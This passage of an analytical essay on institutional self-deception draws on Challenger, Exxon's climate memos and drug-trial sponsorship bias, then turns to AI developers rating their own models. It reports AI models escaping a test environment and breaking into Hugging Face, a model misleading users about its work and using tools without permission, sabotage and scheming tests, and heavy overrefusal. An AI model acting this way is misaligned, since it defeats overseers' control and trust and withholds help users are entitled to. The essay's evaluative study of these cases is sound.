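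At first, any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed. After the tenth flight, NASA treated erosion as tolerable if it stayed below 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. By the seventeenth flight, a newer calculation had lowered the supposed maximum to 0.070 inches. The ring from that flight had lost more than twice as much, but the July 1985 briefing for headquarters did not mention the discrepancy.

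Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. Putty in the joint had hidden the fault during a low-pressure leak test, so NASA raised the test pressure. The theory was reasonable, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which was meant to protect the rings from hot gas. NASA had already raised the pressure in 1984 for the joints between segments. Inspectors had found damage in those joints on one of the first nine flights, but after the change they found it on more than half. Mulloy agreed that the test could cause the damage and that this concerned him.

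Officials also treated the rings' survival as evidence of safety. Feynman recounts that they claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as it had to be for a ring to fail in an experiment. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. An engineer would say that the design had failed, since the beam was not supposed to crack. The damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so the erosion could go deeper on the next flight.

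On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings. Managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later included the flights without damage, and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These counts seem to cover only the joints between booster segments, since nozzle O-rings were often damaged in warm weather too.

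If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose this comparison after the accident, when it knew where to look. People with no stake in a launch also make the mistake of studying only the cases where something went wrong, so leaving out the undamaged flights is by itself weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

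### Did NASA's managers know?

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep paying. Or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, leaves the same question open. According to its summary of the commission's verdict, managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. If they knew, they were lying; otherwise they were mistaken or had deceived themselves.

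A good deal of evidence suggests that NASA's managers were sincere. When Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved a waiver in 1983 that let the shuttle fly without a reliable second seal, he thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Managers made the same reassuring arguments in internal reviews as elsewhere. In August 1985, staff from Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every earlier case of O-ring damage and still recommended flying. People trying to conceal the danger would have been unlikely to compile that list. NASA also let a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, fly on Challenger, which would be surprising if managers privately believed that one flight in a hundred would end in disaster.

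Other evidence suggests that important information did not reach senior officials. In early 1985 an 18-page analysis of ring damage, which included the effect of cold, was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. Senior managers apparently did not realise that Marshall had imposed a launch constraint. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". The officials who decided to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had overruled them. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

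Some managers at Marshall may have deliberately kept bad news from their superiors. But someone who honestly considers a problem solved will also cut it first when shortening a briefing.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the launch resulted from what she calls the normalisation of deviance, rather than from knowing wrongdoing. People notice that something departs from what the design predicts, analyse it, and conclude that it is acceptable. They then come to see it as normal and judge the next, slightly worse departure against it. On her account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules. A waiver was an official procedure, and both engineers and managers had repeatedly approved the joints for flight.

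The commission's documents support her on this point. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". He wrote that everyone had "mistakenly accepted" the position "to fly without fear of failure" while they worked on a solution. The seventeenth flight had changed his mind.

People get used to whatever they see often, even without a motive, so normalisation is not always self-deception. But Feynman thought the launch schedule played a part at NASA. He wrote that when engineers could not keep up with the schedule, the agency altered its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that it could still certify flights in time.

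A large organisation's files will contain warnings about many parts that never fail, so an inquiry that reads only the file on the broken part will find negligence too easily. Feynman guarded against this by also examining the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and he found that standards had slipped there too. Originally, NASA would allow an engine to run in use for at most half as long as test engines had run without failure. For some turbine blades, NASA ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found a crack.

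He found no such slippage in the flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a demanding customer would and treated any error it found as very serious. The software teams worked for the same agency and to the same launch schedule, so pressure alone did not make standards slip. Procedure seems to have made much of the difference, which fits Zsámboki's mechanism.

NASA therefore looks like a case of institutional self-deception. It acted on a belief that its own records contradicted, it had reasons to want that belief, and its mistakes favoured flying. Any single manager may still have made an honest error. The case only partly fits Bénabou's model, because NASA's working engineers did not adopt their managers' confidence.

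NASA redesigned the joint but kept accepting known faults that had not yet destroyed a shuttle. In 2003 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but it had done so on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's launch, engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit but did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded later that year that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked with the board on its report, so its findings do not independently confirm her theory, but a second accident with such a similar history does count in the theory's favour.

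### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Exxon began studying the greenhouse effect in the 1970s. In 1977 James Black, one of its scientists, privately briefed the management committee on it. In 1982 a briefing for company use only, which included a graph of expected warming, circulated widely among managers.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how good such forecasts had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists, and found 16 temperature projections in seven memos and five papers dated between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

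Supran and colleagues digitised the old graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed trends was within the margin of error. They also wanted to give the models a fair test where forecasters had guessed future emissions wrongly, so they calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

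implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre of it. A model that responds correctly to carbon dioxide will do well on this measure even if the world burned less coal than forecast.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate over time, and 12 (75%) were accurate on the second measure. If projections from the same graph count as one, 10 of 12 were accurate over time, which gives the study's upper figure of 83%. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 models by academic and government scientists that an earlier study had assessed.

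A vague forecast can pass this test more easily than a precise one because its margin of error is wider. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than predicting no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the independent models averaged 69%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, was poor and overestimated the warming. But by the early 1980s, Exxon seems to have known about as much about future warming as anyone.

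### What the company told the public

The company sounded much less certain in public. In 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985 had estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and their median estimate was about 2000. The United Nations' climate panel announced a detectable human influence on climate in 1995. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

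Supran and Oreskes (2017) had already measured this contrast in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They classified 187 documents by whether each acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. The documents included internal papers, scientific publications, and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles). One author coded all the documents. As a check, both independently coded 36 of the 187 and agreed on the overall position of 89%.

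Doubt was reasonable for some of this period, so Supran and Oreskes did not penalize documents from 1990 or earlier for questioning whether warming was real, or documents from 1995 or earlier for questioning whether humans caused it. With that adjustment, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

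ExxonMobil had responded to the journalists' original reports before this study appeared. It rejected the allegation that it had suppressed climate research, pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and said that its accusers had relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements". It also published some of the internal documents and invited people to read them all. The articles are a good answer to the charge of suppression, since a company hiding its research would not publish it in journals. But Supran and Oreskes were asking whether the company's message to newspaper readers matched what its scientists were finding.

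Supran and Oreskes studied only the internal documents that journalists, the company and an archive had released, so 80% may not be the true share across all of Exxon's files. A bigger problem is that they treated Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil as one company, although Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999. The early memos came from Exxon and the advertorials before the merger came from Mobil, so a difference between them doesn't show that either company said one thing privately and another publicly. This objection is much weaker for statements made after 1999, because the merged company had inherited Exxon's files and scientists. V. Swarup published a critical comment on the study, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*.

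Exxon's critics have interests too. The 2023 study by Supran and colleagues had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, and two of its three authors disclosed that they had given expert input to climate lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment. These interests matter less than usual because Exxon's old graphs are public and anyone can compare them with the temperature record.

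The evidence suggests that Exxon deceived others. Its management had received accurate forecasts, yet a 1988 internal memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Unlike Lackey's oil company, which was indifferent to the facts about its dispersants, Exxon cared enough about the facts to investigate them extensively, as its files show.

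This doesn't prove that every executive was lying. Raymond was speaking many years after the early briefings and may have talked himself into distrusting climate models. An internal document from 2002 criticizes the climate panel's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty, and its writer seems to have meant it. But if Exxon's leaders were deceiving themselves, they would still need to explain why their doubts appeared so much more often in advertisements than in the company's own papers.

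### Reading a private-public gap

At both NASA and Exxon, an investigator could find alarming internal documents behind a reassuring public position. A gap between internal and public statements is, by itself, poor evidence of self-deception. An institution that is lying must have one, but a thoroughly self-deceived institution might not, because its leaders reassure one another in the same words they use in public. Honest institutions also have such gaps, because they employ people to imagine what could go wrong, and some of those people write frightening memos about dangers that turn out to be small.

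A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose investigators would find a gap at 80% of lying institutions, 30% of self-deceived ones and 30% of those that honestly disagree with their critics. An observer who initially thinks the three equally likely and then learns of a gap should raise the probability of lying from 33% to 57% and lower the probability of self-deception from 33% to 21%. The observer would be right to trust the institution less but wrong to conclude that it has fooled itself.

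It helps to ask who holds the alarming view and what decision-makers risk if the reassuring view is wrong. At NASA, working engineers were the most alarmed, and people higher up were less so. At Exxon, the scientists briefed top management directly. NASA's managers risked astronauts' lives and the programme's future by relying on the reassuring view. Exxon's executives risked far less if their public doubts were wrong, because the harm from warming would fall mostly on other people. The same questions apply when an AI company's staff sound more worried in private than the company does in public.

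Outsiders at the time could answer few of these questions about NASA, but rather more about Exxon.

| | What an outsider could have seen | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 24 flights without a loss; public failures of other solid-fuel rockets | Ring damage on each flight; the waivers; the engineers' memos and higher estimates |
| Exxon | Its scientists' papers; its advertorials; its executives' speeches | The memos and briefings to management; the 1988 strategy memo |

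Nearly all the important evidence about NASA came from the official inquiry. An outsider who heard the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 could have compared it with the record of other rockets and found it hard to believe. That comparison would have shown that the managers were probably wrong, but not whether they believed the estimate.

Much of the contrast at Exxon was public all along. Anyone with access to a good library could have compared the scientists' papers with the advertorials, and that comparison alone gives the 83% and 12% figures. The leaked memos mainly added evidence of what management had been told, and when. Without them, an outsider might reasonably have assumed that the executives never read their own scientists' work.

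## Company-funded drug trials and AI developers' release decisions

NASA's managers and Exxon's executives both took public positions that suited them, but we can't learn from two cases how much interests usually influence conclusions. Medical researchers have measured this in drug trials. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, other people test the same products, and most published trials identify the funder, so researchers can compare the results. If company-funded trials favour the funder's product more often than they should, researchers call the difference sponsorship bias.

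Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results, so if 50% of the other studies did, about 64% of industry-funded ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. A later journal version used the same searches, which ended in 2015.

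The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers newer trials, but it has no comparison group without industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Even the lower figure is so high that one more favourable result adds little information.

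Company-funded trials could succeed more often than other trials even if everyone ran them impartially. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a sensible company will mostly test drugs that already look promising.

### Rival drugs that beat each other

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) gets around this explanation by collecting industry-funded trials that compared two newer antipsychotic drugs directly, and recording which drug each trial favoured. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that the sponsor's own drug came out best in nine trials out of ten. Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) against Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), and Zyprexa won all five. Janssen funded four trials of the same two drugs,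 and Risperdal won three.

Each company may have had good reason to think its drug promising, but that can't explain why the winner changed with the funder. If funding had made no difference, the chance that all three of Risperdal's wins would fall among Janssen's four trials would have been about 1 in 21. Economic studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show the same pattern. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-funded study concluded that the company's own statin was good value, even in comparisons with rival statins.

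A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak rival drug, or a strong one at an unsuitable dose. Heres and colleagues looked at doses, the criteria for admitting patients, statistical methods, the wording of results and the repeated publication of the same trial. Companies can often defend such choices. For example, critics objected to the range of risperidone doses, 4 to 12 mg, in Lilly's trial comparing it with olanzapine. Psychiatric Times' *olanzapine versus risperidone rematch* recounts the reply from Lilly's researchers, who said that doctors could adjust the dose as they would in ordinary practice, that the range matched the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that the typical dose of 7.2 mg was close to the dose in several studies that had shown risperidone to work. These answers are reasonable, and nobody looking at that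 trial alone could tell whether Lilly had chosen the range to favor its own drug.

Authors can also choose which outcomes to stress. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies.

Finally, a company can choose which trials to publish. Suppose its drug and a rival's are equally good, so that each trial is as likely to favour one as the other. If the company runs four trials, there is a 94% chance that at least one will favour its drug. If it publishes only the favourable ones, readers will see a perfect record made up entirely of honest trials. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, which compares the FDA's files with the published literature, lists four trials as unpublished, two of Pfizer's ziprasidone and two of Bristol-Myers Squibb's aripiprazole.

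### How much each mechanism matters

To measure these effects, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) draws on 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs, or the same drug and a placebo, but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funders.

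On average, a drug looked 49% more effective in trials involving its manufacturer or marketer than in trials that compared it with the same competitor without that involvement. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which the makers of both drugs had something to gain. She also found that companies fund more effective drugs and pick weaker competitors. The simple ratios from Lundh and colleagues therefore mix sponsorship bias with the effects of these choices, and Oostrom's comparison separates them.

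Observable differences in trial design, such as dosage, length and the kind of patients enrolled, explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error runs up to 45%. Publication explained much more. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials she could find, the effect fell by 20%. But most unpublished trials never surface. Her data contained results for just 23% of 163 relevant antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. In what she calls a back-of-the-envelope exercise, she estimated that the effect would fall by about 90% if her data held only one in four of the trials run and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she had found.

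The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Among antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically significant, so Oostrom's study does not independently confirm what Heres and colleagues found.

Selective publication misleads doctors, but the company still has the unpublished trials in its files. If its managers remember them, the company is deceiving other people, not itself. If they know only the published record, they may end up like the leadership in Zsámboki's example, which plans the next year from its own press releases. Finding sponsorship bias does not show which of these has happened.

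### From many studies to one

If the ratio of 1.27 were due entirely to bias, about 21% of the favourable results in industry-funded studies would not have been favourable without it (1 − 1/1.27 ≈ 0.21). The other 79% would have been favourable anyway, although bias might have exaggerated some of them. A critic who dismissed every favourable result as a product of its funding would therefore be wrong in about four cases out of five.

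Oostrom rightly thinks readers should still discount sponsored results substantially. Someone who knows only who funded a trial should apply the average discount, then reduce it if they learn, for example, that the company registered the trial in advance and published all its other trials. The discount reflects the reader's uncertainty and doesn't accuse the trial's researchers of anything.

Financial interests also don't always push results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments and found larger effects in those that industry had not funded. One possible reason is that a company loses money if overly favourable animal results lead it to run expensive human trials that fail. The industry-funded papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19,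 compared with 21 of 28), but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

An AI developer that rates its own model is in much the same position as a company that funds its own drug trial, and discounting its rating seems fair for the same reason. But a convenient rating is only weak evidence that a particular developer is deceiving itself. If honest developers would give 80% of their models a low-risk rating, a developer that always gave that rating would be only 1.25 times as likely as an honest one to give it to any one model. A long run of convenient ratings would be stronger evidence, but only if some of the models were dangerous enough that an honest developer would have said so.

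### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

To measure sponsorship bias in AI, researchers would need many assessments of the same thing by people with different interests, as Oostrom had for drugs. OpenAI and Anthropic produced a little of this evidence in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on both companies' public models, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If the two companies had been like Lilly and Janssen, each would have found its own models safer.

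Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), working for Anthropic, concluded in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, although o4-mini did worse on many individual measures. They found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. But they also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was among the models most prone to encourage users' apparent delusions, and that the Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage unnoticed in a simulation. They attributed most of the difference in sabotage to a test set-up that hindered OpenAI's models.

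OpenAI (2025) likewise reported mixed results. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each, to test whether models would scheme, for instance by lying about what they had done. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI noted that Claude matched o3 in one jailbreak test after correcting for errors by the automatic grader, which a company trying to make its rival look bad would be unlikely to point out.

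These results are only weak evidence against a crude version of the incentive theory, in which a company's tests always favor its own products, because neither company used neutral tests. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, which should have made its models look worse than a rival's. Anthropic used software that it had built for Claude, and o3 and GPT-4o made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Such differences could hide a modest bias in either direction. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

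The two companies also had less reason to criticise each other than the drug makers did. Each knew the other was about to publish findings about it, and Anthropic shared its results with OpenAI before release to avoid misunderstandings. More importantly, Lilly gained when Janssen's drug looked worse, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both gain if the public thinks the most capable models are safe enough to use. Bowman and colleagues wrote that no model they tested from either developer was "egregiously misaligned". That may well be true, but if both companies were too optimistic about AI in general, testing each other's models would not reveal it.

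An assessor with no models to sell is better placed to notice shared optimism. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report, it partly disagreed on one point, the early-warning threshold, and the two differed in the direction one would expect from Anthropic's incentives. One case is far too little to establish a pattern, and an honest disagreement over a hard measurement would look the same.

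Researchers studying a larger collection of such cases would face the problem that Oostrom had to solve for drugs. Drug companies choose promising drugs, and people who are optimistic about AI may be the most likely to join a company that builds it. The opinions of its staff would therefore differ from those of its critics even if no salary had changed anyone's mind. Researchers would do better to compare assessments of the same model on the same test, or to follow the same people as they change jobs.

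### Decisions that cost the developer something

Inconvenient conclusions might be better evidence against self-deception than convenient ones are evidence for it. A developer that gives up revenue because of a bad test result has let unwelcome evidence change what it does, at least on that occasion. How much this reveals depends on how much the decision cost, whether outsiders already knew about the problem, and whether the company had another reason to act.

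In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (19 August 2026) attributes the pause to safety risks the company had detected in its next model, Astra. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (2026) instead presents it as a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both may have contributed.

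OpenAI was already under public scrutiny when it announced the pause, and it lost little time. A company that had privately concluded there was nothing to worry about might also have paused for two weeks, to reassure customers and governments. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, after a delay to strengthen its security. The released model refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, which probably loses OpenAI some customers, although the company plans to give vetted security specialists fuller access. OpenAI also said it was prepared to slow down again.

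It did so within weeks. In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had paused training of some of its most advanced models because of recent security concerns. By then it had disclosed several more incidents, and researchers and officials were calling for stronger oversight, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (2026). This pause also followed public exposure, though some of that exposure came from OpenAI's own disclosures.

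OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. The company had planned to release the model in October, and it was better than its predecessors at writing and at working through long tasks unaided. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's researchers found in internal tests that the model misled users about what it had and hadn't done more often than the previous version. It also sometimes began tasks without asking permission, and it tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also lists honesty among the tests the model failed.

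OpenAI found these faults in its own tests, before the model reached the public. It could perhaps have called them minor, released the model and waited for complaints. The news instead came out the day before its annual developer conference, when a company would normally want something new to show. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

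The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it appears to. OpenAI intends to reuse the underlying model for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and promised more models soon. GPT-6 Astra, the nearest substitute, was already out. OpenAI therefore gave up only the extra revenue a somewhat better model would have earned over some months, and it gained a reputation for caution when it badly needed one.

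The model's faults would also have been bad for business, even apart from catastrophic risk. Customers who hand long tasks to an AI system need to know whether it has done them, so a model that misreports its work is a worse product. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model therefore shows that the company can act on unwelcome evidence about faults its customers would notice. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a model that pleased customers but had a small chance of causing a disaster, the case in which self-deception would do the most harm.

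Some invented figures illustrate how much the other motives matter. Suppose a developer that weighs its evidence fairly would shelve such a model 60% of the time, and a self-deceived one 20% of the time. An observer who initially thought self-deception was 50% likely should lower that probability to 25% on learning that the developer shelved the model. But if public scrutiny and the fear of disappointed customers raised the self-deceived developer's rate to 45%, the observer should lower the probability only to 43%.

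The shelving should not count against OpenAI just because the company had something to gain from it. If a critic treats a release as proof of greed and a cancellation as proof of public relations, nothing the company does could count in its favour. Both decisions fit several explanations, but the cancellation is somewhat more consistent with fair-mindedness than a release would have been.

Calls for the whole industry to slow down are harder to interpret. Executives at Anthropic made one earlier in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. A general slowdown would set each company back less than stopping alone, because its rivals would slow down too. It could even benefit whichever company was ahead. Someone sincerely worried about AI would support such a plan, but so might someone who mainly wanted to protect a lead.

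Outsiders also see only some release decisions. They learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because the press reported that OpenAI had shelved it. If a developer found similar faults in another model and released it anyway, outsiders might never hear about the tests. A few well-publicised cancellations would then make the developer look better than it is, just as a few published favourable trials do for a drug. Medical journals reduced this problem by requiring companies to register trials before starting them. A developer could similarly list every model it is considering for release before testing begins, and later publish which tests each one failed and what it decided.

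## A structured dispute between forecasters about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. None of them was there to defend a company's product, so the project gives some idea of how people disagree about AI risk without that motive. FRI used adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing views work together to design tests of their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

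### Eight weeks of argument

FRI recruited 11 "sceptics" from a forecasting tournament it had run in 2022. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Two were experts in a relevant field and nine were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

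Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. In log odds, the gap between them shrank by about 8%, and argument may not have caused even that change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

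The two groups were closer on some other questions.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

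The sceptics expected AI to become powerful and thought it could be dangerous in the long run. But they thought that the world usually changes slowly, and that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out this century. The concerned participants thought humanity's survival would require many things to go right, and pointed to the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived on their continents. Either view could be sincere. The sceptics put most of the danger after their own deaths, which might suggest a comforting bias, but they also called a 1% risk high, and several were worried by their own estimates.

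### What would change their minds

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was and how dangerous they would consider AI if that event happened.

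The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would be 30.3 points apart. If it did not, Yael would drop to 19.4% and they would be 19.2 points apart. Together they gave a positive finding about a 22% chance, which makes the average future gap

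0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The question therefore narrows the gap by about one point. The reduction is about 5% on FRI's own logarithmic measure of disagreement. FRI found no question that would settle much more than a tenth of the dispute by 2030.

The sceptics look more stubborn than they were if their updates are measured in percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 1%, a tenfold increase in the odds. Blake was less responsive than most measures of the sceptics as a group would suggest, and participants differed a good deal within each group. Some of the concerned participants thought such a finding would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

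In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters also gave only a 9.7% probability to a set of benchmark results that AI later achieved.

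This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. But it doesn't show that the sceptics should have given up their view of the danger, because they had said in advance that such progress would hardly affect it. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if it didn't.

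FRI has since surveyed larger panels. Its 2025 survey asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, so anyone who expected less progress than in the "slow" scenario still had to pick it. In spring 2026, FRI asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Experts and superforecasters can therefore agree about when powerful AI will arrive, much as the two groups did in 2023, and still disagree about whether it will be catastrophic.

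### Should honest people end up agreeing?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who follow Bayes' rule cannot disagree if they have the same prior and their opinions are common knowledge. Opinions are common knowledge when each person knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% that a model is dangerous. Each privately runs a separate test with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both tests are alarming, so each announces 75%. Each can infer the other's result from the announced number, so both move to 90% without describing their tests. If Ben's test had been reassuring, he would have announced 25% and both would have returned to 50%.

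Aumann's proof covers any kind of evidence. Ann's estimate is *X* in every situation where it is common knowledge that her estimate is *X* and Ben's is *Y*. Her estimate would therefore still be *X* if all she knew was that she was in one of these situations. By the same reasoning, Ben's would still be *Y*. But they would then have the same information and the same prior, so *X* must equal *Y*.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that similar results hold for people who aren't perfect reasoners or aren't quite sure of each other's honesty. It also follows that Ann shouldn't be able to predict whether Ben's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given, but in real arguments people can predict this easily. Cowen and Hanson think this happens because most of us believe, on little evidence, that we reason better than others. They call the resulting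 disagreements dishonest because we criticise other people for the same habit. By this they mean that we deceive ourselves about why we disagree, not that we lie.

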